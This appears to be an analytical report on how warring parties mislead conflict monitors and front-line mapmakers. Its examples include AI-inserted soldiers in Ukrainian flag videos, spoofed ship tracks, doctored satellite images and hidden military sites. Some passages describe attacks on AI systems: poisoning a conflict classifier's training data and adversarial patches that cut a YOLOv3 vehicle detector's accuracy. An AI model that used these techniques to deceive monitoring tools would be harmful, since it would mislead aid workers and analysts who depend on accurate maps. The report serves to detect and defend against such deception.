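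There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a party to a conflict poisoning the training data of a model that classifies or forecasts conflict. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because few people are likely to have looked and a successful attempt would resemble ordinary model error. Developers of small models can check for poisoning fairly easily by removing all records that rely on one side's outlets, retraining the model and seeing which labels change. If the model stops labelling one side's battles as attacks on civilians once the other side's news agency is removed, developers should check the agency's articles for planted claims.

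## Flag-raisings and altered video aimed at front-line maps

Parties to a conflict can plant misleading pictures as well as text. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers and bloggers have supported false claims about who controls a village or town by publishing videos that really show the place. The likely targets include people who draw online maps of the front line.

### From a video to a line on a map

*Where is Ukraine's front line?*, a 2025 article by the Kyiv Independent, describes how front-line maps are made. Soldiers or drone crews film the fighting, and the videos appear on Telegram. Mapmakers geolocate them, compare them with satellite images and statements from both sides, and decide whether to move the line. DeepState, the leading Ukrainian map, also has contacts in army units. Ukrainian commanders said its updates usually come two or three days after events.

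The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research organisation, publishes another widely cited map. ISW analysts write its daily report, the *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment*, using only public material, such as social media posts and commercial satellite images.

Other organisations copy these lines. REACH (2026), a humanitarian research initiative, took the front line on its January map of Ukraine from DeepState. If a false video led DeepState to move its line, the error could reach aid workers who had never seen the video.

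Geolocation can identify the village in a video, but before marking it as captured, a mapmaker also needs to know that the soldiers were really there, that the footage is recent and that the soldiers stayed. In *The Grey Zone*, delwinstrategy quotes the US Army's definition of control, which requires enough physical influence over an area to stop the enemy using it or to let friendly operations succeed. The enemy may still fire into the area but can't move ground troops through it. Two soldiers who raise a flag and are killed an hour later don't meet that standard.

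A flag can still be useful evidence. delwinstrategy argues that it is a fair reason to mark a village as controlled, up to the point the soldiers reached, if there is no credible sign of the enemy operating there. How much a flag video adds depends on how often the force publishes them from villages it doesn't control. Suppose B controls one in five of the villages it might plausibly have captured, and publishes a flag video from 80% of the villages it controls. The table uses invented rates for the villages it doesn't control.

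| Share of uncontrolled villages with a flag video | Likelihood ratio | Probability that B controls a village with a video |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, because few soldiers can get in | 16 | 80% |
| 40%, because soldiers slip in to film | 2 | 33% |
| 80%, because AI can add the soldiers | 1 | 20% |

In the last row the video adds nothing, since 20% was the probability before anyone saw it.

### Soldiers sent in to be filmed

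Gaps in the front line made it possible to stage flag-raisings. By 2025 Ukraine was short of infantry and its positions were far apart, while Russia attacked in groups of one to three soldiers, who often slipped between those positions. Some of these groups held up flags for a drone camera. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes this as an attempt to exploit mapmakers' methods and dates it to September 2025 or earlier.

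The videos accompanied inflated claims. According to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2025), Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, said in August 2025 that his forces had taken 3,500 square kilometres since March, while ISW estimated about 2,346. In December a Russian general told President Vladimir Putin that his troops had captured the town of Siversk. Euromaidan Press' *Russia claims it captured Siversk and portrays its victory as inevitable* (2025) reports that geolocated footage indicated only that they had entered the eastern part.

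Ukraine has staged flag-raisings too. On 6 November 2025, soldiers of its 425th Assault Regiment drove into a contested part of Pokrovsk to put a flag on the council building. The Kyiv Independent judged the operation to have put "narrative over military logic". It also found that Kyiv had declared several villages liberated when it had regained firm control of little or no ground. delwinstrategy accuses Skala, a Ukrainian assault unit, of using photoshopped and recycled images from Pokrovsk. Roman Pohorilyi, a co-founder of DeepState, said his project had sometimes not acted on the Ukrainian General Staff's announcements.

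### Soldiers added by AI

ISW first noticed AI-altered flag videos on 11 June 2026. The makers used an AI model to insert a soldier with a flag into real footage of a settlement, so nobody had to risk entering it. Detection software linked some of the videos to two public video generators, Sora from OpenAI and Seedance from the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI has been closing Sora down, but ISW expects Russian sources to switch to other models.

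The institute counted at least 35 suspected videos between 1 June and 30 August, with eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software rated at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. ISW thinks the real total is higher, because the software sometimes misses changes that a trained observer can see. But some of the others could be genuine, and ISW doesn't say how many ordinary flag videos appeared in the same months, so a mapmaker can't use the count to estimate how likely the next video is to be fake.

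Geolocating these videos usually gave the correct location, because the streets and buildings in them were real. ISW thinks Russian sources probably filmed front-line settlements specifically as input for AI models. Several bloggers published maps or reference points with their videos, which made the location easier to confirm. A mapmaker who treated a successful geolocation as proof of authenticity would therefore have accepted altered videos.

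The faults were mostly in the soldiers and flags:

- In a video from Dolynka, in Zaporizhzhia region, the soldiers had the wrong proportions.
- In Mykolaipillia, in Donetsk region, a flag seemed to melt into a roof.
- In Khrystoforivka, according to a Ukrainian Telegram channel, a flag unfurled without wind and the soldier then disappeared, starting with his head.

Some videos also had inconsistent shadows. The makers hid faults by zooming, panning and cutting quickly, so each soldier was visible only briefly. Some joined a close-up of a flag to a wide view of the settlement to make the two look like one scene. They also mixed real and altered clips, so one genuine scene in a montage doesn't make the rest reliable.

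Distance alone made some of the claims implausible. In August, Russian sources posted a likely altered video of a flag in Oskil, a village in Kharkiv region, but ISW (2026) had seen no evidence of Russian soldiers within 17 kilometres of the village.

### The Bilyi Kolodiaz video

On 27 July 2026 Divgen, a Russian blogger with more than 75,000 Telegram subscribers, posted drone footage of a soldier with a Russian flag on the edge of Bilyi Kolodiaz, a town in Kharkiv region. Divgen cited "our own sources" as saying the 127th Motorised Rifle Regiment's third battalion had finished capturing the town.

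The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* describes how open-source researchers exposed the video. GeoConfirmed, a project that geolocates war footage, confirmed that it showed the area around the town. But partway through, the soldier vanished for no visible reason, and then the flag did too. A researcher known as Playfra compared the video with a satellite image and estimated that the soldier was three metres wide. The accurate geolocation let Playfra use real landscape features as a scale.

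DeepState's analysts said the town was still fully under Ukrainian control. GeoConfirmed called this the first AI-simulated capture, but ISW (2026) had already reported likely AI-generated flag videos from around Kupiansk and Borova in mid-June.

Russian bloggers also questioned the video. On 30 July a source covering Russia's northern forces reported that their commander, Yevgeny Nikiforov, had dismissed the commanders of the regiment and its first battalion over the footage, but the dismissals remain unconfirmed. Another blogger, Anatoliy Radov, suggested that the unaltered video came from a private chat used by the unit's commander, which would not show who added the soldier.

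Despite the exposure, Russia's defence ministry announced the "liberation" of Bilyi Kolodiaz a week after Divgen's post, according to NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation. At the time, Ukraine's General Staff put Russian forces 10 kilometres outside the town.

### Whom the videos are meant to convince

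One explanation is that officers use the videos to deceive their superiors. ISW notes that several of the units credited in them had been performing badly. A blogger called Voin DV credited the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade with capturing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. A Ukrainian military observer had reported in March that the brigade's superiors had investigated it and found it had exaggerated its gains. A Russian pro-war channel described a commander who hid lost territory by sending flag videos to superiors, until one showed a soldier whose legs didn't touch the ground. The channel didn't publish that video.

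ISW also thinks the videos help persuade foreign governments that a Russian victory is inevitable. At a meeting with commanders on 3 July, which ISW considers staged, Putin exaggerated Russian advances in the city of Kostiantynivka. At least four suspected or assessed AI videos from the city appeared that day and the next. A Kremlin aide said Putin stressed the city's capture in a call with US President Donald Trump on 4 July. The timing fits a coordinated campaign, but it would also fit units hurrying to support a claim their leaders had just made. It also doesn't show that anyone in Washington believed any of the videos.

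Russia has a motive to influence the maps, because they contradict its leaders' claims. Pressorg24's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине* repeats figures from the Financial Times. In September, Putin claimed that Russia had gained 6,500 square kilometres since January, while open-source analysts estimated at most 1,500. ISW put Russia's net gain from January to October, after Ukrainian counterattacks, at 119 square kilometres.

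ISW describes the videos as a grassroots effort by several bloggers and some units, not a standard military practice. The videos it had seen featured at least 10 regiments and brigades. Yet in the same report, ISW calls the videos part of a "deliberate cognitive warfare campaign". Both descriptions can be true if units fake videos for their own reasons and the ministry then finds them useful. The ministry has circulated several, including one from the city of Dobropillia in which the flag suddenly seems to hang from its opposite edge. It may have known that they were fake, or its officers may have deceived it.

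The best-supported motive for the units seems to be deceiving their superiors. A general would be more likely to dismiss officers for deceiving him than for carrying out his own campaign, although he might dismiss them for getting caught. NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) describes a second reported dismissal, near Dobropillia in December. ISW said it was unclear whether this was part of a wider effort against false reporting or an isolated case.

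ISW (2025) describes the institute's purpose as improving the United States' ability to conduct military operations and respond to threats "in order to achieve U.S. strategic objectives", so it isn't a neutral observer of the war. ISW's judgments about the Kremlin's intentions deserve more caution than its descriptions of faults, which anyone can check against the videos. It also doesn't map Ukrainian units, and it collects little information on Ukrainian activities beyond official statements and public reporting. Its count covers only Russian videos, so it can't show which side fakes more.

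### Russian accusations and fakes elsewhere

Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. In July 2026 its defence ministry said that a video of a Ukrainian flag going up in Kostiantynivka was AI-generated. RT's *МО* (2026) lists the faults the ministry named: a figure in a window moved unnaturally, the flag behaved oddly, and three soldiers delivered a message without opening their mouths. Lenta.ru's *ВСУ уличили в публикации созданных ИИ фейков о Константиновке* (2026) also reported the accusation but attributed it to the press service of Russia's southern forces. Both reports repeat the Russian military, so they don't corroborate each other. Still, the alleged faults resemble those in the Russian videos, and an independent analyst could test them in the same way.

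In August, just after Ukraine announced that it had liberated 26 settlements, Voin DV posted videos of Russian flags said to come from nearly 30 places in the area. It presented them as a reply to Ukrainian flag videos. ISW judged that some of the videos were probably AI-made and some were old footage passed off as new. Software rated scenes from six of the settlements as altered, with high confidence.

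There seems to be no comparable count of altered videos for Ukraine or any other war. The fake bombing footage from Sudan would mislead a monitoring tool about attacks more than about territory, and Russian fakes may be starting to do the same. Katola (2026), in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, reports that in November a blogger posted a clip of a supposed Russian artillery strike on the city of Druzhkivka, and that ISW cited the clip as AI-altered. A fake strike could be worse for an event database than a fake flag, because it could add an attack that never happened.

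### How mapmakers changed their methods

ISW now puts infiltrations on a separate layer of its map. In a video from August, it explains the distinction between places that Russian soldiers have slipped into and places where it has verified an advance or control (ISW, 2026). In June, for example, footage showed a Ukrainian drone hitting a Russian soldier on the edge of Kupiansk-Vuzlovyi. ISW classed his presence there as the result of an infiltration mission. With only one layer, ISW would have had to ignore the soldier or move the front line to include him.

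WarMapper announced a similar change in *Ukraine maps are back*. It replaced the "grey zone" of contested land with "Forward Operating Areas", which extend only as far as the furthest known Russian activity. It now marks areas as "occupied" more slowly, because soldiers may regularly pass through a place without holding it. DeepState keeps a grey zone. When a flag video appears, Pohorilyi said, his team asks whether the soldiers have dug in, whether they are still alive and whether Russia can reinforce them.

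This caution can delay the mapping of real advances. delwinstrategy argues that DeepState can be slow to acknowledge Russian gains, partly because of its political alignment. Ignoring every small group would also mean missing some important advances. In August 2025, Russian infiltrators pushed more than 15 kilometres through Ukrainian lines near Dobropillia. The Ukrainian military dismissed them as a few scouts and saboteurs, but DeepState spent a day questioning soldiers and then drew the breach on its map. A Ukrainian battalion commander told the Kyiv Independent that the high command would have reacted later without that update.

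A separate infiltration layer works well for staged flags, because the soldiers were there and the map can record their presence without implying control. But if a mapmaker accepts a video in which AI has added the soldiers, the layer will show soldiers in a village that none has entered. ISW therefore recommends examining the people and flags more closely, since checking the location again won't help.

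Evidence that a party didn't mean to provide can also help. In August 2026, footage showed Russian forces shelling a position in Ozerne, east of Sloviansk, where Russian sources had claimed gains. ISW concluded from this that Ukrainian troops had recently advanced there. The inference is fairly safe because an army has little reason to shell its own soldiers.

A defender can answer with its own video. After Russian channels claimed the village of Mohrytsia, Ukraine's 21st Mechanised Brigade filmed on a street there. *Могрица против AI-фейка*, published by Командиры Провала, a site that campaigns against Russian commanders, describes the exchange. The brigade's video is strong evidence against complete Russian control but, like a flag video, it shows only that soldiers could reach one place, not who held the rest of the village.

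### Whether any map or AI tool was misled

Staged flag-raisings have probably led some mapmakers to change their maps. Pohorilyi said that Russian and Ukrainian channels treat video of soldiers with flags as proof and think they can redraw their maps based on it, though he didn't name any channels. No major independent mapping project is publicly known to have moved its front line because of an AI-altered video. DeepState continued to show Bilyi Kolodiaz under Ukrainian control, and ISW assessed that on 31 August Ukraine still held most of the settlements claimed with suspected or assessed AI footage.

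The Russian military's own maps may have been the least accurate. In June a Ukrainian military spokesman said these maps showed several villages near Huliaipole as captured while Russian troops still had orders to capture them. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2026) describes a leaked defence ministry map with similar errors. That map dates from April, two months before ISW noticed the first AI-altered flag video, so ordinary false reports were apparently enough to cause the errors.

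In November 2025, an unauthorised edit briefly added a false change to ISW's map, but this was tampering with the map itself rather than with the evidence used to make it.

People, not AI tools, judged the footage in these cases. Volunteers and analysts geolocated the videos and decided what to draw on the maps. Software helped ISW look for signs of alteration. There appears to be no public case of an AI tool mistaking one of the videos for evidence of a real capture.

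A tool could still pick up the false claim without analysing the video, because the defence ministry announces a capture and news agencies report it. Mistral's model sometimes did this in GDI's test, stating the supposed capture of Volnoye as fact. Designers of tools that do analyse video could reduce the risk by separately recording which place is shown, whether the soldiers are authentic and who controls the territory, so that a correct geolocation would answer only the first question.

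## False satellite images, decoys and spoofed sensor signals

A monitor who distrusts video from the front line can turn to satellite images and ship-tracking data, which the warring parties usually don't collect. Suppose the ceasefire between A and B also keeps heavy guns away from the line and bans arms deliveries by sea. B can't easily tamper with a satellite, but it can deceive the monitor in three ways. It can hide a real gun or park a dummy in a field. It can falsify a signal so that a ship seems to be somewhere else. Or it can edit the finished satellite image to put A's guns beside the village.

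The right check depends on where the deception happened. A photograph of a dummy gun is genuine, so looking for signs of editing won't expose the dummy. An edited image usually doesn't match another satellite's picture of the same place.

### How software recognises a vehicle from above

Satellites and drones take more pictures than analysts can look at, so software often searches the images first. An object detector such as YOLOv3, an older but widely used model, draws boxes around parts of an image. It gives each box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object, and reports only the boxes that score above a threshold.

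The detector learns from labelled examples which features tend to go with trucks, such as an outline of a certain size, the texture of a roof or a road nearby. A decoy with enough of these features gets a high score. A real truck's score can fall if someone disguises its outline or covers its roof with an unfamiliar pattern. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) examines both kinds of change.

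A large drop in confidence doesn't always mean that the tool misses a vehicle. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a truck normally scores 0.8. If a pattern cuts the score by a quarter, to 0.6, the tool still reports the truck, but if it cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.2, the truck disappears from the output.

Armies were using decoys to mislead aerial reconnaissance long before AI detectors existed. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) mentions dummy tanks and mock airbases, and suggests that AI-generated pictures of rocket launchers could now have a similar effect without anyone building a decoy. A physical decoy that fools a trained analyst would probably also fool a detector, since the detector learned from people's labels. But recent experiments on overhead images have mostly tested ways to hide real vehicles from detectors, so there is little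 public evidence on how often decoys cause false detections.

### Printed patterns on cars

An adversarial patch is a pattern designed to mislead a detector. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches against a version of the YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead pictures of cars. They first pasted the patches into existing images. An optimised patch on the roof cut the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 6%, where 100% would mean that it found every car and made no false detections.

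A random pattern on the roof also cut the score, to 20%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop in performance mainly to the optimised design, but on this measure the random pattern caused a 36-point drop, compared with 50 points for the optimised one. Almost any large, unusual object on a roof seems to confuse this detector.

The physical test used printed patches on or around three cars, filmed from a building at about 40 metres and a drone at about 60 metres. Across more than 7,000 frames, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. Patches around the car worked best in computer tests, but patches on the roof worked better outdoors, probably because they moved with the car and stayed in view.

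Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), so the measurements are probably several years older than Woo and Lee's paper. The table reports the detector's confidence, not the number of cars it missed. The patch designers also had full access to the detector, which B would rarely have.

A newer test was less successful. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) put a printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, at distances equivalent to flying 12 to 49 metres above a full-size vehicle. In the 21 pairs within the heights they had simulated, the detector found the vehicle every time.

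Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't prove that the decal never works. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes is:

(1 − *p*)²¹

That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 13.3%, so the researchers treat 13.3% as an upper limit. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, which the test can't rule out. The only physical success came from one of the closest photographs, outside the simulated range.

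In the simulations, the decal succeeded against a model that labels every pixel in 69% of cases from a height of 19–30 metres, but in only 4% from 50–63 metres. Against four object detectors, it rarely worked, and an ordinary decal of the same size worked half to nine tenths as often. Shrestha and colleagues warn that studies that don't test an ordinary decal may attribute to the pattern an effect that any object placed on the vehicle would have.

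These results suggest that printed patterns are a much smaller problem for satellite images than for images from low-flying drones. At one setting in the simulation, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels wide. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same decal would be about seven pixels wide, and most of the pattern would blur away. To hide the gun from a satellite, B would probably do better to put it in a shed than to use a printed pattern.

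The patches in these experiments deceived software, but a person would still have seen a car with an odd pattern on its roof. There appears to be no public case of a party to a conflict using such a patch against a monitoring tool.

### False ship tracks

A ship's Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts its identity number, position, speed, course and voyage details by radio. International rules require it on ships over 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. The system was meant to prevent collisions, but sanctions investigators and conflict monitors now use it too.

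An AIS message carries no proof of who sent it, so a receiver accepts any message in the right format. The position in the message normally comes from the ship's GPS receiver, and civilian GPS signals generally lack authentication too. A crew can therefore broadcast a false position, and an outsider can transmit a false GPS signal that causes a ship to report the wrong position without its crew intending to. Someone can also invent a track for a ship that is elsewhere or doesn't exist.

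Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts first noticed invented tracks because of a website that ran simulated sailing races. The website had fed data on its simulated yachts into a public tracking site, which displayed them among real ships and passed the data on to other services.

In February 2021, tracking data showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the navy said the positions were false. The analysts found a distinctive pattern in the position messages and searched a global database for it. The search turned up suspect tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

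They then compared tracks with satellite images taken at the same time and confirmed false positions for 15 warships from seven countries. No matching ship appeared at any of the suspect positions they checked. When the same ships broadcast normally, the images showed a ship at the broadcast position every time.

Similar checks have exposed false tanker tracks. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) covers the *Skipper*, which the US Coast Guard boarded in December 2025. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) covers the *Pirop*, a Russian-flagged tanker.

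| Ship and date | Broadcast position | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| US survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen*, September 2020 | North Sea, then the Baltic | Radar image showed two small trawlers nearby but not the 100-metre ship |
| HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships, September 2020 | Off Ireland | Optical image showed none of the six, and photos and news reports placed them in port |
| HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate, June 2021 | Sailing to Sevastopol in occupied Crimea | Witnesses and a live webcam showed them in Odesa |
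| *Skipper*, July 2025 | Persian Gulf, towards Iraq | Radar image showed no 333-metre tanker there, and a tracking firm placed it at Iran's Kharg Island |
| *Skipper*, October–December 2025 | Off Guyana | Satellite images, including one of the ship at a Venezuelan oil terminal |
| *Pirop*, August 2026 | Near the Bosporus and 800 km away | The same ship can't be in two places at once |

In these cases, tracking software displayed the false positions as real, but nobody has shown that a navy or government acted on a false warship track. The analysts also couldn't establish who produced the tracks. Eleven warships from NATO and allied countries seemed to enter Russian or disputed waters, but two Russian warships also seemed to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters.

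The *Defender* case shows how a false track could be dangerous. Four days after the false trip to Sevastopol, the destroyer did sail past Crimea, and Russia said its forces fired warning shots. The ship was broadcasting its true position, which showed it on a normal course about 1.8 nautical miles inside the waters Russia claims. Global Fishing Watch points out that if the ship had not been broadcasting, someone could have supplied a false track showing it closer to shore.

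A false signal caused alarm in November 2026, during a US naval blockade of Iranian oil exports. MarineTraffic, a public tracking site, showed a supposed Iranian supertanker called *Khat Shekan* sailing through the Strait of Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship then signalled that it had passed the blockade. According to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), the tracking company TankerTrackers said within hours that the ship did not exist, and satellite images showed no vessel making the journey.

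At about the same time, President Donald Trump said that any Iranian ship trying to break the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea". No attack on the phantom ship appears to have followed. But a tool that used the same data to count passages through the strait would have included this one. News articles also covered the supposed voyage, including Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026), so an event database could have picked it up from them. The sender is not publicly known.

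Switching AIS off and then broadcasting a false position can also hide the location of a ship that never moved. *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) describes a North Korean-linked tanker that stopped transmitting in April 2023. Ten days later, tracking screens showed it off southern China, but a satellite image showed that it had not moved.

### Interference that moves many ships at once

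A transmitter that overpowers GPS in an area of sea gives false positions to every ship whose receiver accepts its signal. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) cites incidents in the eastern Mediterranean in 2023 and 2024 that made more than 100 ships appear to be at airports. A person would probably notice the error if a tanker appeared at an airport, but software that counts ships leaving a port might not detect it.

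The broadest measurement comes from Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, who analysed the tracks of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their software predicted where each ship should be next from its speed and course. It flagged a reported position if the ship:

- was more than 5 kilometres from the predicted place;
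- seemed to travel faster than 60 knots; or
- was on land.

An episode counted only if at least 70% of positions over half an hour broke one of these rules. The software then searched for places where several ships had such episodes at the same time. This separates regional interference from a faulty transmitter or a dishonest crew, which normally affects only one ship.

The researchers found 31 persistent hotspots. At least 22 showed strong evidence of GPS spoofing, and 13 of the 31 matched incidents that others had documented. A typical hotspot involved ships from 30 flag states, which makes a conspiracy among crews unlikely. To test for false alarms, the researchers ran the method on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels in a typical port and no more than 1% in any port.

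One hotspot was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after its reported position jumped. The same pattern had appeared there that January. The method also detected spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war.

False GPS signals deceive ships' own equipment as well as monitoring tools, but deceiving monitors may not be the purpose. Raymaker and colleagues suggest that interference near Gaza may be a side effect of air defence, although ship data can't confirm this. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *SeaSpoofFinder* that AIS ship-tracking data alone isn't enough to identify who is responsible. They also found that their filters missed some harmless errors in busy waters, such as ships that seemed to jump back to port.

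A method that looks for groups of ships will miss a single tanker that falsifies its own track. On 5 July 2025, outside interference made the tanker *Skipper* appear to circle an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. Within hours, according to SkyTruth, its operators had probably started to broadcast a false route. A service that attributed every odd position that day to regional interference would have missed the deliberate deception.

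### Fake satellite images from the Iran war

Editing a satellite image is often easier than building a decoy or transmitting a false signal. In 2014 Russian state television showed a fabricated picture of a fighter jet firing at Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, an image was doctored to show damage at India's Adampur airbase. Strick (2026) collects these and other cases in *OSINT Field Notes #13*.

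The best-documented fake of the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel came from the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state. It posted "before and after" images of a US radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the "before" image to Google Earth imagery from February 2025 and found that it showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The "after" image was a copy altered with AI. Buildings had changed shape, but Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* notes that a row of parked cars was in the same position in both images, which were supposedly taken a year apart.

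Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine images from two satellite companies showed damage there. A tool that checked only whether the base had been hit might therefore have accepted the fake as confirmation. It could then have recorded the wrong damage, or a second strike in Qatar that never happened.

DW also examined pictures of burning oil fields in Qatar. One still had a visible watermark from Gemini, Google's AI system. Another, posted by an account impersonating the Chinese satellite-image analysis company MizarVision, showed plumes of smoke that were nearly identical to one another. Iranian missiles had targeted gas facilities in Qatar, so the false pictures again accompanied a partly true story.

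These images were aimed at human viewers and spread widely among them. The *Tehran Times* post alone had more than 950,000 views, though views don't show how many people believed it. There is no public evidence that a conflict-monitoring tool recorded an event because of any of them. An AI detector helped to expose the watermarked image by rating it 73% likely to be fake, though DW advises caution because such programs also produce false alarms.

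AI images also deceived journalists during the war. The Decoder reports that *Der Spiegel* and other German outlets published some supplied through an Iranian agency network. The New York Times counted more than 110 AI-generated fakes in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, but that total includes ordinary pictures and videos as well as satellite images.

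### The Google Earth image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google added an AI image generator to Google Earth, its online atlas of satellite and aerial pictures. Users could zoom in on a place, press "create image" and describe what they wanted to see. Google suggested uses such as property plans and a view of Pompeii before the eruption.

Researchers immediately tried the tool on other subjects. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that NPR staff easily made pictures of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and of a flooded US Capitol. Henk van Ess, an open-source investigator, asked for scenes including a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater, and the tool refused none of his requests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), nuclear weapons researcher Matt Korda describes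 putting a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one in an image.

Google replied that it blocked harmful topics and gave every generated image a hidden watermark, SynthID, that its own software could detect. Korda says that researchers quickly disproved the claim about detection, and that most people who come across a dramatic picture won't check it anyway. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports, in Google's defence, that other users couldn't see the generated images in the main Google Earth view.

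Google Earth's AI image generator didn't alter the maps that other people or tools used, so a fake could have reached an automated monitoring tool only if someone had saved it and posted it elsewhere. Still, many investigators disliked having the generator in the same product they use to expose fakes. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, quotes Google as acknowledging that people "uniquely trust" Google Earth.

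Google removed the feature on 31 July while it worked on "stronger guardrails". The published fakes were demonstrations, and no monitoring tool is known to have mistaken one for a real event. People could still make such fakes without the feature, since the makers of the Bahrain fake had apparently combined Google Earth pictures with Google's AI months earlier.

Korda thinks fake satellite images are unlikely to start a war or influence military targeting by themselves, but could cause panic and sway public opinion. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that governments may also become more likely to dismiss real satellite images as fake. A party that really had moved guns into the village could dismiss the monitor's images in this way.

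### A missile site under copied trees

An edited satellite image can also hide a real site. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex Maps, Russia's most-used mapping service, had covered a missile site near the Kronstadt naval base with pieces of forest copied from elsewhere. The Insider's *Russian tech giant Yandex puts fake forest over satellite image* describes visible seams and repeated patches of trees.

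Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026) reports that Google, Apple and Microsoft map images taken before April 2026 showed missile batteries where Yandex showed forest. More recent images showed the site without the batteries, and Yle suggested that the mobile launchers had moved. Comparing map services therefore exposed the false forest, but a monitor who relied on an old image could still have reported missiles that were no longer there.

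Yandex had previously blurred military sites, which can draw attention to them. Euromaidan Press' *Russian maps blurred 119 of Russia's own military sites* describes how this revealed sites in the Nordic and Baltic region. Ukraine's long-range strikes seem to be a reason for the secrecy. In December 2024 a Moscow court ordered Yandex to mask an oil refinery in Ryazan after several attacks.

Copied trees could be more effective than blur, because software searching for vehicles would find only ordinary forest and nothing to flag for an analyst. Strick warns that a less repetitive edit, perhaps made with AI, would have been harder to notice. But there is no evidence that the Kronstadt edit deceived an automated tool, and it didn't deceive the Finnish analysts for long.

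Altered images also hide military sites outside Russia. Strick found copied forest over a military area in Seoul on the South Korean service Naver Maps. In 2013 a researcher bought an aerial picture of the Dutch airbase at Volkel in which trees, fields and invented roads had replaced a weapons storage area. A tool that takes all its images from one supplier may therefore miss a site even if the supplier isn't a party to the war.

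### Comparing different sensors

A deception that works on one sensor often fails on another. Optical satellites photograph reflected light, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own radio pulses and can detect large metal objects at night and through cloud. Thermal sensors measure heat, and radio receivers pick up transmissions such as the AIS signals that ships broadcast.

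A painted wooden gun may look right in a photograph but reflect radar poorly. A convincing dummy tank might also need a warm engine and the radio traffic of a real unit. B can supply all of these, but each one adds work and another chance of a mistake. Anyone can type a supertanker's name into a false message, but it is far harder to put a 333-metre steel hull in front of a radar satellite.

Suppose 90% of the unfamiliar tankers on a tracking site are real, so the odds that any one of them is real are 9 to 1. A radar image shows a ship at the reported position for 95% of real tankers and for 5% of phantom ones, where another ship happens to be. If the image shows no ship, the likelihood ratio is 5/95, or 1/19. The odds fall to 9 to 19, and the probability that the tanker is real drops from 90% to about 32%. If the image does show a ship, the probability rises to 99.4%.

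The calculation assumes that the radar image and the broadcast come from the same moment. When Global Fishing Watch did its study, the European Sentinel-1 radar satellites imaged most places in Europe about every two days, so many suspect tracks had no matching image. A false track that lasts three hours may fall entirely between two images. Scientific American notes, in connection with the *Skipper*, that port records and shipping agents can help when images are missing.

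Ship-tracking sites share AIS data with one another, and map services can use the same images, so matching results from several of them may come from a single source. A monitor needs to know who collected each signal or image, and when.

Even independent sensors may confirm only part of a claim. For example, a thermal satellite could detect a real fire at a Qatari gas plant, and a monitor might then trust a fake photograph of the damage, although the heat shows only that there was a fire.

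### When satellite companies delay their images

All of these checks depend on getting a genuine image in time. The Decoder reports that in March 2026 the US company Planet Labs lengthened its delay for pictures of the Middle East from four days to two weeks. According to DW, many commercial providers had restricted high-resolution images to prevent their use in choosing military targets. The restriction also kept the images from people checking claims about strikes. Hvylya's *Real satellite images vanish over the Middle East*, which relays a report by The Economist, says that the delay left no readily available picture to compare with a fake.

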